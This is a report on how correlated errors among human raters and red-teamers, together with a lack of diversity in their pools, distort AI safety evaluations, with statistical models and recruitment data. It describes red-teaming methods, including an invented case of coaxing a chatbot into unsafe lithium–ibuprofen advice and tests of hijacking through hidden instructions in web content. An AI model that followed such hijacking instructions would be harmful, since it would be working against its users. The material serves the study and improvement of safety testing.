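# Diversity and correlated errors among the raters and red-teamers who evaluate AI safety

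## Who judges whether an AI system is safe, and what counts as an error?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether, and how often, an AI system does things that its developers or the public would consider harmful, such as explaining how to build a weapon or encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts. Software can run most of the test, but at some point people have to decide what counts as harmful in a given case. A *rater* (also called an annotator or labeller) judges a system's output, for example as safe or unsafe. A *red-teamer* looks for flaws in the system by trying to make it behave in harmful or forbidden ways. An evaluation draws its raters or red-teamers from a *pool* of people, and the raters who judge a particular item are that item's *panel*.

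Evaluators usually put several raters on a panel because any one of them may make a mistake. This protects against mistakes that differ from person to person, but not against those that everyone on the panel makes. Raters in the same pool often share a country, an employer, a set of instructions, and sometimes a chat group. Errors that different people tend to make on the same items and in the same direction are called *correlated errors*. They are hard to spot because raters who share a mistake agree with each other, just as they would if they were all correct.

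### One item, from attack to release decision

The term red-teaming comes from war games by way of cybersecurity, according to a 2025 post on AI testing by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In AI, it usually means that testers learn what a model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly with different tactics to make it do that. The designers of the exercise first write a threat model, which describes the system, the weaknesses they care about and the people involved. In a separate survey of 23 red-teaming tools, CSET notes that the threat model also determines what counts as harmful output.

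In an invented case, a red-teamer tries to get a chatbot to give medical advice without caveats. She poses as a man who takes lithium for bipolar disorder, has hurt his back, and wants to know if he can take ibuprofen for a week. He adds that he doesn't want to hear about doctors. The chatbot replies that most people tolerate the two drugs together at normal doses, but that it may be wrong and he should check with a pharmacist. The reassurance is bad advice, because ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood, sometimes enough to poison the patient.

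Five raters receive the prompt, the reply and a written policy. Three mark the reply safe and two mark it unsafe. The majority vote becomes the item's label (some evaluations take an average instead), and the two dissenting votes usually disappear from the record. The evaluators repeat this for perhaps a thousand prompts about the same hazard. If 40 replies are labelled unsafe, the system's violation rate is 4%; the corresponding figure in red-teaming is the attack success rate. The developer considers this rate when deciding whether to release the system. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that developers also use such labels as training data and reward signals, so a bad label can affect a model's behaviour as well as its measured safety.

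*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a real benchmark of roughly this kind, run by the non-profit MLCommons. Its official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories, and each system receives a grade from Poor to Excellent. A group of language models judges the replies, and people rate a small share of them to check the models. CSET likewise found AI scorers in over half of the tools it surveyed, and no tool that explicitly provided for human scoring. Ghosh and colleagues still rely on human annotators for the "ground truth" behind their evaluator models, so they stress that all annotators must follow the same rules.

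Raters err by mislabeling an item, whereas red-teamers typically err by never writing the item at all. If no one in the pool knows that lithium interacts with common painkillers, no one asks the chatbot about it, and the results don't reveal the gap. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of flaw or harm that nearly everyone in a pool fails to notice. CSET's list of red-teaming risks includes harms that testers fail to anticipate and teams that do not resemble the users or attackers they stand in for. CSET also warns against reading the results as an assurance of safety, since red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none.

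### Why more raters help, and when they do not

If each rater is right on 70% of items and the raters err independently, the majority vote of five raters is right about 84% of the time, and that of 25 raters about 98%. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong. But if the raters all err on the same items, the majority is right 70% of the time regardless of the number of raters.

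Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. One measure of where a panel falls is its *effective number of raters*, the number of independent raters whose average would be as precise as the average of the panel's correlated raters.

Raters who never talk to each other are not necessarily independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain in *Jury Theorems*, their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such people still read the same evidence, think in the same concepts and work under the same conditions, and that each of these common causes makes their votes more alike. Worse, people who are right most of the time overall can be wrong most of the time on a particular class of misleading items. If each rater is right on only 30% of that class, the first calculation is reversed, so a majority of five is wrong about 84% of the time and adding raters makes a wrong majority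 label more likely.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a model that separates the parts of an error. For tasks with one true answer, they write the label that a rater gives as

label = μ + β + ρ + σ

where μ is the true label, β the difficulty of the item, ρ a stable tendency of the rater (expertise, say, or a leaning towards one label) and σ the noise of the moment, such as fatigue. Averaging over a panel shrinks σ. It shrinks ρ as well, provided the raters' tendencies point in different directions. It leaves β alone, because every rater faces the same item; in one of their illustrations two annotators make the same mistake about an ambiguous health claim. The proviso about ρ matters a great deal for safety evaluations. The model treats ρ as a trait of an individual, but if a company recruits all its raters in one place and trains them in one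 way, part of ρ belongs to the whole pool and does not average out either.

The noise term is substantial. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, ran the same chatbot-rating task twice, four months apart, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. A small panel can also miss disagreement between raters. Evaluators typically collect one rating per item, or three to five, but Aroyo and colleagues collected 40 per question for each of 990 conversations. On about a quarter of the conversations, the votes for safe and unsafe were close to even, with 15 to 25 on each side. If 40 raters are split 20–20, three drawn at random will all agree 23% of the time, and an evaluator who saw only those three ratings would think the item was clear.

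### Four things a rating can measure

In practice, a rating can be meant to measure any one of four things, which this report calls *targets*. The discussion so far has used "right" and "wrong" as if a single standard applied. Whether a rater has made an error depends on the rating's target, as the lithium reply shows.

| Target | What settles the matter | A rater marks the lithium reply "safe" |
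|---|---|---|
| A fact | Pharmacology | Error: the combination can poison the patient |
| Compliance with a written policy | The text of the policy | Correct, if the policy requires only a disclaimer |
| The view of a population | The spread of opinion in that population | A legitimate view, to count along with the others |
| The view of the people harmed | The judgement of people who take lithium | Little weight, unless the rater is one of them |

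The second row reflects a real standard, described by Ghosh and colleagues, under which raters set aside their personal views and judge only by the policy. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, raters check whether the reply contains advice and whether it contains a disclaimer, but do not assess accuracy. Under such a rule, the two dissenters on the invented panel made the mistake, though they may well have known their pharmacology. The rule is sensible because few raters can check a drug interaction, and it also makes labels more consistent. However, a low violation rate in this category is little evidence that the advice is true.

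When the target is a fact or a policy, evaluators often treat a verdict by designated experts as correct and call it a *gold label*. But experts do not always agree on a verdict. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate.

When safety is judged by a population's view, the sample of raters can misrepresent that population, as in any survey, even though no rater can be wrong about their own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that capturing a representative spread of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters from the population. Most datasets have far fewer raters per item.

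The case for asking the people harmed is that experience can be a form of expertise. In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) compare such experience with the training of a doctor who labels medical images. They note that among people who have suffered online abuse, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse. A rater who belongs to the demographic group that the content concerns is an *in-group rater*. But group membership is only a rough stand-in for the relevant experience. Denton and colleagues cite work in which feminist and anti-racist activists improved hate-speech labels. People who take lithium share a relevant experience, but they are not a demographic group.

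### Is disagreement noise or information?

Most annotation projects have treated disagreement among raters as noise to remove through better training or majority vote. The best argument for doing so is that a company that moderates content has to apply one policy to everybody, and under one policy two raters who disagree cannot both be right. Röttger and colleagues call this the prescriptive approach. In their account, disagreement is useful chiefly because it signals that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the rule and object to it, which they can't do when the labels blend raters' private opinions.

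Detailed guidelines can make raters agree more. Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group that gave personal views agreed 73.9% of the time on average, and the group with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20 for the first group and 0.78 for the second. A third group received only a short definition of hate speech and agreed no more than the first (72.5%, kappa 0.15). The experiment was small and covered one kind of content. It also measured agreement rather than correctness, and raters who follow the same guidelines can all repeat a mistake in them.

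Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that the usual practice assumes a single truth where there may be several plausible answers. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite earlier research on two datasets of human preferences between AI replies, which found that raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples and that pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about AI harm, warns that averaging disagreement away can leave an AI system with a narrow set of values. For safety work, the strongest objection is more practical. A majority vote discards the minority's evidence, and the minority may be the people who can see the harm, as the two dissenters could in the lithium case.

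Much of the dispute is resolved once evaluators state which target they have. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach superior, and criticize datasets whose makers never chose between them. Some of the dispute remains because raters can disagree on a single task for several reasons. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish raters who misunderstood the task, policies that allow more than one reading, and people who hold different values. They studied a public dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. Some raters misread the task and marked replies unsafe because the *user* had written something harmful. Others marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The gold label for such replies was "safe", but the policy was unclear on this point, and clarifying it would mean choosing whose idea of an adequate reply to adopt. When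 a single decision is still required, Xu and colleagues suggest following the courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissents.

When every rater makes the same error, there is no dissent to record, so both the people who want less disagreement and those who want to learn from it will miss the error. Röttger and colleagues come closest to dealing with this problem. They recommend a diverse group of raters even under strict guidelines, because all guidelines have gaps that raters fill with their own judgement.

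### Three routes to the same mistake

Raters with similar backgrounds can make the same error even if they have no contact and share no instructions. If none of the five people on the lithium panel has taken or dispensed the drug, they will probably all judge the reply to be cautious and helpful. Their shared lack of knowledge is a common cause in Dietrich and Spiekermann's sense, and having them work separately would not give them that knowledge.

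Raters may also make the same errors because of *social influence*, a change in a person's judgement caused by contact with other people's judgements. For example, one rater might tell a forum that any reply with a disclaimer should pass, and others might then begin to pass such replies. Denton and colleagues list several forums that crowd workers set up outside the platforms, mainly to support one another, but this does not show that members copy each other's ratings. People also tend to be connected to others like themselves, which is called *homophily*, so raters who are in contact tend to have similar backgrounds. When two friends make the same mistake, one may have persuaded the other, or both might have made it anyway.

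Shared training or instructions can lead people to agree even if they have never met and have different backgrounds. In the Twitter experiment, the jump in agreement came from a document. The evaluator wants this agreement if the document is right, but if it has a gap, everyone who follows it will make the same mistake. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) traces biases in language-understanding datasets to the instructions that the datasets' creators wrote, not only to the annotators' own habits. Denton and colleagues report that workers often regard the client as better informed, and when a task is ambiguous they try to guess the client's view instead of raising the problem. A whole pool of workers may then reproduce the assumptions of the people who commissioned the evaluation, even when the instructions don't state them.

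The three routes to correlated error need different remedies: recruiting different people, keeping raters apart until they have voted, or rewriting the instructions. The labels alone rarely show which remedy an evaluator needs, because all three routes lead several people to err in the same direction on the same item.

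## What happens to a result when raters make the same mistakes?

Suppose raters score how harmful a reply is from 0 to 10, and the evaluator averages the panel's scores. Each score has four parts:

score = t + c + g + e

Here t is the value the item should get under the evaluation's target. The pool error c is the error everyone in the pool makes on every item, such as general leniency. The group error g is the error the whole pool makes on this particular item. The rater's own noise, e, differs from person to person and averages zero. The same model works when the target is a population's view, in which case t is the population's average score and c is the gap between the pool's usual opinion and the population's.

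Suppose the lithium reply deserves an 8. The pool is lenient by half a point (c = −0.5), nobody in it knows about the drug interaction (g = −3.5), and individual noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The panel's average will then be about 4. Increasing the panel from five raters to 100 reduces the standard error from 0.9 to 0.2, but the average stays about 4 points too low.

Averaging over many items does a little more. If the pool is too strict on some items and too lenient on others, the group errors partly cancel in the system's overall score. They don't cancel if they are all in the same direction. A pool that knows nothing about drug interactions will underrate the harm on every prompt about them, and adding more such prompts won't correct this. Averaging over raters or items therefore doesn't remove the pool error c.

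### Bias in one pool, correlation across many

Once an evaluator has hired a pool, c + g is a fixed number for each item. Every panel she draws from the pool is off by that amount, which statisticians call *bias*. The raters' remaining errors are independent, so two panels from this pool will tend to give similar results.

Now suppose she has yet to pick a contractor, and that many pools are on offer, some too strict about the lithium reply and some too lenient. From this point of view c + g is a random quantity that changes from pool to pool. Two raters from the same pool share it, so if one of them scores too low, the other probably does too. If c + g has variance τ² across pools and individual noise has variance σ², the correlation between the errors of two raters from the same pool is

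r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The raters do not change between the two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about voters, whose votes are independent once we hold their common causes fixed.

An evaluator with a single pool and no answer key cannot estimate τ². The scatter of the scores on the lithium reply reflects only σ, and it would look the same if the pool's average were correct. She needs either items with a known answer or a second pool. She also has to correlate the raters' errors rather than their raw scores, because accurate raters' scores are correlated just from being close to the correct answers.

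### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Let each of n raters have an error with variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the sum of their errors has n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms, each equal to rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With independent raters, r = 0 and the bracket equals 1. To find the effective number of raters, set this variance equal to that of an average of n_eff independent raters, s²/n_eff, and solve:

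n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

As n grows, the variance falls towards rs² rather than zero, and n_eff rises towards a limit of 1/r. When some pairs of raters are more alike than others, the average correlation replaces r, which is why mixing groups can help.

When raters' errors have a correlation of r = 0.1, which would look negligible in most contexts, 100 raters are equivalent to about 9 independent raters (100/10.9). A thousand are equivalent to 9.9, and the figure never exceeds 10 however many raters are added.

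| Correlation r | 5 raters | 25 raters | 100 raters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 20.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

When raters' errors are weakly correlated, a small panel gives almost as much information as the same number of independent raters, but a large panel gives far less. An evaluator who treats the 100 raters as independent will report a margin of error that is too narrow by a factor of √10.9, or about 3.3.

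The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish named the bracketed factor the *design effect* in 1965. People in one household resemble each other, so interviewing all of them adds less information than interviewing the same number of people from different households. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows more generally that a set of information sources with dependent errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources.

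*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) mainly studies AI judges, but it also estimates that ten human labels per item are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. By the formula above, this implies an r of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 for human raters and a ceiling of 6 to 12 independent raters. The annotators judged how one sentence bears on another, which differs from judging safety. The estimate also treats annotators as interchangeable and takes the majority label of 100 annotators as the truth. Any mistake that most of them shared was therefore counted as the right answer, so the true correlation could well be higher.

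#### Spending a budget

If the group errors on different items are unrelated, an evaluator who wants an overall comparison should add more items before adding more raters per item. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, considers tests in which people choose between two models' replies. If a share ½ + δ of people prefer the better model, detecting the difference reliably takes about 2.63/δ² independent judgements, or about 730 when the split is 56 to 44. Lee treats this as a best case because dependence between judgements can only make detection harder.

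If judgements of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, 730 judgements are still enough with one rater per prompt. The evaluator needs about 1,020 judgements with five raters per prompt, and about 2,480 with 25. With only one rater per prompt, however, she can't tell which prompts people disagree on. Adding prompts doesn't remove an error that the pool of raters makes on all of them.

She could also give each rater more time. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) models voters who start at chance and grow more accurate at a steady rate as they study a question. With a fixed total of hours, one voter who uses all of them does better than three who split them, unless being in a group makes the three learn more than twice as fast. This comparison assumes that the three voters' errors are uncorrelated, so a group whose members tend to make the same mistakes would do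 worse than the model predicts.

### Majority votes

Many evaluations collect a safe or unsafe vote instead of a score. Condorcet's jury theorem is the starting point for analyzing these votes. If an odd number n of independent voters are each right with the same probability p > ½, the majority's accuracy rises with n and approaches 100%, because the share of correct votes converges to p, which is above one half.

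*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that an arbitrarily chosen sequence of independent voters will almost surely not satisfy the theorem's conclusion. An evaluator who relies on the condition on p therefore has to show that her raters are right more than half the time on the kind of item in question.

The political economist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that independence is stronger than the theorem needs, provided that the average correlation between votes is low enough. Arrhenius and Markström restate his result as a lower bound on the majority's accuracy. If all voters have the same p and all pairs the same r, the bound simplifies to

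P(majority correct) ≥ (p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/n_eff]

so the effective number of raters appears here too. With 101 independent raters who are each right 70% of the time, the bound is 95%. With r = 0.1 it is 64%, and adding raters can never lift it above 66%. These figures are guarantees, and the majority may do much better. Arrhenius and Markström explain that the bound can be far too low because it uses only the correlations between pairs of voters and ignores how larger sets of them vote together.

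In fact p and r together don't determine how often the majority is right. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, proves this with two families of voting patterns. In one, positive correlation lowers the majority's accuracy, and enlarging the jury can make it worse up to a certain size. In the other, correlation has no effect at all. The cause of the correlation makes a large difference, as three invented panels show. In each of them the raters are right 70% of the time overall and r is about 0.1:

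- Items differ in difficulty. Raters are right 84.5% of the time on half the items and 55.5% of the time on the other half. As the panel grows, its majority approaches 100% accuracy, because even on the hard items most raters are right.
- Some items are misleading. On about 12% of items raters are right only 30% of the time, and on the rest about 75% of the time. A large panel gets nearly all of the misleading items wrong, so its accuracy approaches 88%.
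- Raters copy an influential colleague. Each rater adopts the colleague's verdict on about 32% of items and otherwise judges independently. When the colleague is wrong, the others are right just under 48% of the time. A very large panel therefore repeats the colleague's mistakes, and its accuracy falls towards the colleague's own 70%.

The misleading items illustrate a theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who conclude that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. Their theorem assumes that voters share evidence that points the right way more often than the wrong way. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading (cases where it points neither way count half). In an AI evaluation, the shared evidence could be a policy document or a reply that sounds cautious.

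The influential colleague is a simple case of the *opinion leader* model that Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989. Braha and de Aguiar review this work in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) and note that a single influential source can limit a group's accuracy no matter how large the group is. In the example, r is the square of the probability of copying, so even frequent copying can produce only a modest correlation. In *Bridging Dependence* (2026), Karge translates opinion-leader models into covariances and correlations so that results about one kind of model can be applied to the other.

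A large group can still become nearly infallible if the average covariance between its members shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Braha and de Aguiar attribute this result to the economist Marcus Pivato. If each rater in a pool of 1,000 compares notes with five friends, almost all pairs of raters are still strangers, and the average correlation due to friendship is tiny. But a gap in the written guidelines affects every pair, so the average correlation it causes does not shrink as the pool grows. Contact between raters can also keep the average correlation from shrinking if everybody listens to the same few people. In simulations by Braha and de Aguiar, social networks dominated by a few highly connected members produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks of mostly local ties.

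Negative correlation, where one rater tends to be right when another is wrong, is better than independence. But a variance can't be negative, so the average correlation among n raters can't fall below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for five raters and about −0.01 for 100. Common causes usually raise the correlation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes negative correlation as a rare possibility.

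### Average error minus diversity

People who argue for diverse panels often appeal to an identity that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1995 for combinations of neural networks. The social scientist Scott Page later made it widely known as the *diversity prediction theorem*:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared difference between the panel's average score and the true value. Average individual error is the mean squared difference between each rater's score and the true value. Diversity is the mean squared difference between each rater's score and the panel's average. Collective error equals average individual error minus diversity. The proof splits each rater's difference from the true value into her difference from the panel's average plus the panel average's difference from the true value, then squares the sum and takes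 the mean across raters. The cross terms vanish because differences from an average sum to zero.

Diversity can't be negative, so the panel's average is never worse than its typical member, though it can be worse than its best one. It is tempting to conclude that a more diverse panel is always more accurate. But a new rater changes both terms at once, as three panels show for the lithium reply, whose true score is 8:

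| Scores | Average individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 16.7 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 3, 4, 8 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| 3, 4, 0 | 35.0 | 2.9 | 32.1 |

Replacing the third rater with a pharmacist who scores the reply 8 raises diversity and nearly halves the collective error. Replacing the third rater instead with someone who thinks only abusive language is harmful, and who scores the reply 0, also raises diversity but doubles the collective error. More diversity is certain to reduce the collective error only if the average individual error stays the same or rises by less than diversity does.

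Random clicking also counts as diversity. In the error model, expected diversity is s²(1 − r)(n − 1)/n. It rises when raters' errors become less correlated, which lowers the collective error, but also when raters become noisier, which increases the collective error. An evaluator who sees only that scores have spread out can't tell why. Diversity here means differences in scores rather than backgrounds, so three raters from three continents who all score the reply 4 have a diversity of zero. The identity is about averages of numerical scores, so it doesn't carry over to majority votes.

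Suppose two panels of three raters decide by majority vote, and each panel has an average accuracy of 70%. If the raters on the first have accuracies of 100%, 100% and 10%, that panel is never wrong. If the raters on the second are each 70% accurate and err independently, that panel is right about 78% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström point out that the first panel's success is due entirely to its two perfect members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes differences in people's ability from differences in the basis for their judgements. Raters who are equally accurate for different reasons can make less correlated errors without any loss of accuracy.

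### In red-teaming, one finder is enough

The case for including unusual people is stronger in red-teaming than in rating, because a flaw still gets found if only one red-teamer notices it, while a rater who is alone in noticing a problem gets outvoted. An unhelpful rater also makes the average less accurate, whereas an unhelpful red-teamer does no harm beyond the cost of her pay. The relevant measure for a red team is therefore the share of flaws that none of its members find.

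If each of n people independently finds a given flaw with probability p, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 people and p = 0.1 for every flaw, this is 0.9²⁰, so the team misses about 12% of flaws. Doubling the team to 40 reduces this to about 1.5%.

Suppose instead that half of the flaws are easier, so that each person finds each of them with probability 0.2, and that nobody in the pool can see the other half. An average person still finds 10% of all flaws. The team of 20 misses about 1% (0.8²⁰) of the visible half and all of the invisible half, which leaves about 51% of all flaws unfound. Doubling the team reduces this by little more than half a percentage point. The individual hit rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

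The correlation between two people's finds in the second case is about 0.11, close to the value used for raters above. Here too, the correlation alone doesn't determine the share of flaws missed. If a tenth of the flaws are easy (p = 0.4) and the rest are hard but visible (p about 0.067), the average and the correlation are the same, yet the team of 20 misses only 23%. A larger team would eventually find the hard flaws, but never the invisible ones. For a given average hit rate, a team misses the smallest share when every flaw is equally easy to find, so a calculation from the average alone tends to underestimate the share missed.

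The overlap between testers' finds can also be misleading. When every flaw has p = 0.1, about 31% of the flaws the team finds have only one finder, which suggests that others remain. When half the flaws are invisible to every tester, only about 6% of those found have a single finder. Seeing the same flaws reported repeatedly, the evaluator may conclude that the search is nearly complete, although the team has missed half of the flaws.

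Raters can also miss a flaw that only one red-teamer found. If a red-teamer with unusual knowledge gets the chatbot to endorse taking the two drugs together, the attack counts as a success only if the panel marks the reply unsafe. Raters who share the other testers' blind spot will mark it safe, so the results will omit the flaw.

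## Who is in the pools, and how are they chosen?

The flaws a pool can spot depend on whom the evaluator recruits and whom she drops. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, of which 190 covered automated attacks and only 38 covered attacks by people. The human red-teamers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and security specialists, and some exercises stated no requirements for taking part. Participants worked for between half an hour and two weeks, in return for fixed pay, prize money or just the chance to contribute to AI safety.

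### Crowdworkers and contractors' staff

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures about the people in one of its early exercises. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 people in the United States, 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where clients post small paid tasks, and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. Only 115 of them filled in the demographic survey. About two thirds of these had a college degree, twice the share in the US population, and about four fifths were white, which is slightly above the US share. Nobody was under 25 and only two people were 65 or older. One person chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish", although nearly a fifth of US residents are Hispanic. (The survey results count each person under a single ethnicity, so some Hispanic respondents may have chosen "white".)

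These figures describe everyone who signed up, but about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Because the survey was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues couldn't check whether those 50 resembled the rest, or whether people with different backgrounds wrote different attacks. They noticed that nobody had asked the models for malicious code, and suggested that a pool with more domain experts might have tried it.

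Technology companies also buy data work, which includes labelling data and checking AI outputs, from contractors in poorer countries. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development ministry, identifies India, the Philippines and Kenya as the dominant countries at the lower-paid end of this market. Other centres include Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Vietnam, Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Venezuela and Argentina. Most workers are between 20 and 35 and many have degrees, though GIZ takes this profile from a 2017 study. Some are independent contractors who find tasks on online platforms. Others work in outsourcing firms' offices, where supervisors and software track their speed and accuracy. In September 2025 Uber began a pilot in 12 Indian cities that lets its drivers label data.

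GIZ covers all kinds of data work, from outlining objects for self-driving cars to moderating social media, so the raters on a given safety evaluation may be quite different from the workers it describes. But if a developer hires a single outsourcing firm in Nairobi, for example, nearly all of its raters will be young, educated people in one city, trained by the same supervisors.

### Developers' staff and invited experts

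A developer's own staff influence the results even when outsiders do the testing. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they know the model and its earlier results. After the exercise, the company has to decide whether each finding falls under an existing policy and, if so, whether it violates that policy. Staff can therefore leave out a risk they don't recognize, either before the outsiders start or after they finish. OpenAI partly guards against this by also asking external red-teamers to refine and broaden the areas of testing.

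OpenAI recruits these outsiders to fit the areas it has chosen. For GPT-4, its priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and whether the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, misinformation and bias were more important. Ahmad and colleagues say a team's ideal make-up may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language, but they give no figures for any team. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives scientific and security expertise, knowledge of regional politics, and languages as examples of useful diversity.

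OpenAI reported that more than 100 external red-teamers tested GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024. Between them they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, which makes them a far more international group than Anthropic's crowdworkers. However, many of the languages may have had only one or two speakers on the team, so the team could easily miss a flaw that appears only in one of those languages. Only ten people took part in the first of the four phases of testing, when the model was still in development.

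A group can also vary a lot in nationality and very little in training. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who work on red-teaming and live in eight countries on three continents. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The researchers also identified 107 red-teaming datasets and code repositories, of which 39 came from universities alone, 34 from universities working with companies, 19 from companies alone and 15 from open-source communities. The interviews are less informative about red teams inside companies, because only three of the 16 industry practitioners the researchers invited agreed to take part.

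*Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with only 15 people who do this work: six in technology companies, five university researchers, two at independent red-teaming firms and two on government projects. The interviewers found them through social media and referrals from earlier interviewees, so the counts show the range of employers but not how common each one is.

Public events are open to more people, but the participants select themselves. In 2023 the AI Village, a group of security and AI specialists, held a large public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Anyone who attended could try to break a chatbot, but people who go to hacker conventions are not representative of chatbot users. Online contests don't require travel, but they tend to attract people who already enjoy attacking AI systems or think they have a chance at the prize.

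### What developers disclose about outside evaluators

Developers report safety test results in system cards. The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how much can depend on a few experts. In one test, the model has to find errors in laboratory protocols. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote the questions, and 12 independent experts with PhDs answered them for comparison. OpenAI starts to treat a model's score as a possible sign of danger when it reaches the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, 36.4%. With 12 people, this is roughly the third-best expert's score. Twelve different experts might well have produced a different threshold, although GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% and would have passed a somewhat higher one too.

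For three newer biology tests, OpenAI based its provisional thresholds partly on surveys of 14 external experts. In describing these surveys, OpenAI does not state the experts' fields, countries or employers, how it found them, or whether the same 14 people answered each time. If they did, and they shared a mistaken idea about what makes a model dangerous, all three thresholds could be wrong in the same direction.

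OpenAI identifies its outside testers by organisation. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra's biological capabilities, and the company Irregular tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Another company, Gray Swan, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could hijack the model, using 1,810 attacks from contests it had run earlier in the year. OpenAI mentions an expert review in its summary of SecureBio's work but doesn't give the number of experts or their backgrounds. OpenAI has also worked with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and the security of its agents.

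Developers have decent reasons to withhold some of this information. People who test whether a model can help build a weapon may not want the public to know who they are, and in a group of 12 even a table of ages and nationalities could identify somebody. But a developer could still disclose how it recruited the group and which specialties were missing. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether two organisations that reached the same conclusion did so independently or drew on people with the same training.

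In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Six technology companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for an external auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is not yet clear who will fill these roles. Evaluators with a different employer have less reason to flatter the developer, but they may well have the same training as the developer's staff. If the companies turn to the specialist organisations that already test their models, the new roles will add scrutiny but few new people to the pool.

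### How each requirement narrows a pool

Evaluators often don't realize how much they have narrowed a pool. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews from late 2022 and early 2023 with 52 people who had hired workers on online platforms, mostly Mechanical Turk, for AI projects. Of the 52, 38 were working on research and the rest on commercial products. Many thought of their workers as "the general public", even though they used multiple filters to decide who could take part.

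Clients usually considered language and location first. Some accepted only native English speakers, or only people in countries where English is the main language. One wanted workers from Britain, Australia and the United States and so posted tasks during working hours there, which favours people who are free to do them during the day. The same client read the longer answers and tried to guess the writers' ethnic background from their style. Location filters are sensible if the evaluator wants to know the views of the US population, but they're harder to justify if the system will have users all over the world and the evaluator wants to know whether it harms any of them.

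The pool also depends on who hears about the work. In 2023, OpenAI invited applications to a standing network of external red-teamers. An open call can reach people the staff don't know, but it still depends on who follows OpenAI's announcements. Recruitment through contacts reaches fewer kinds of people, as the next section explains. Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access to unreleased models gives red-teamers an unfair advantage in research or business. That advantage probably also attracts people who already work on AI.

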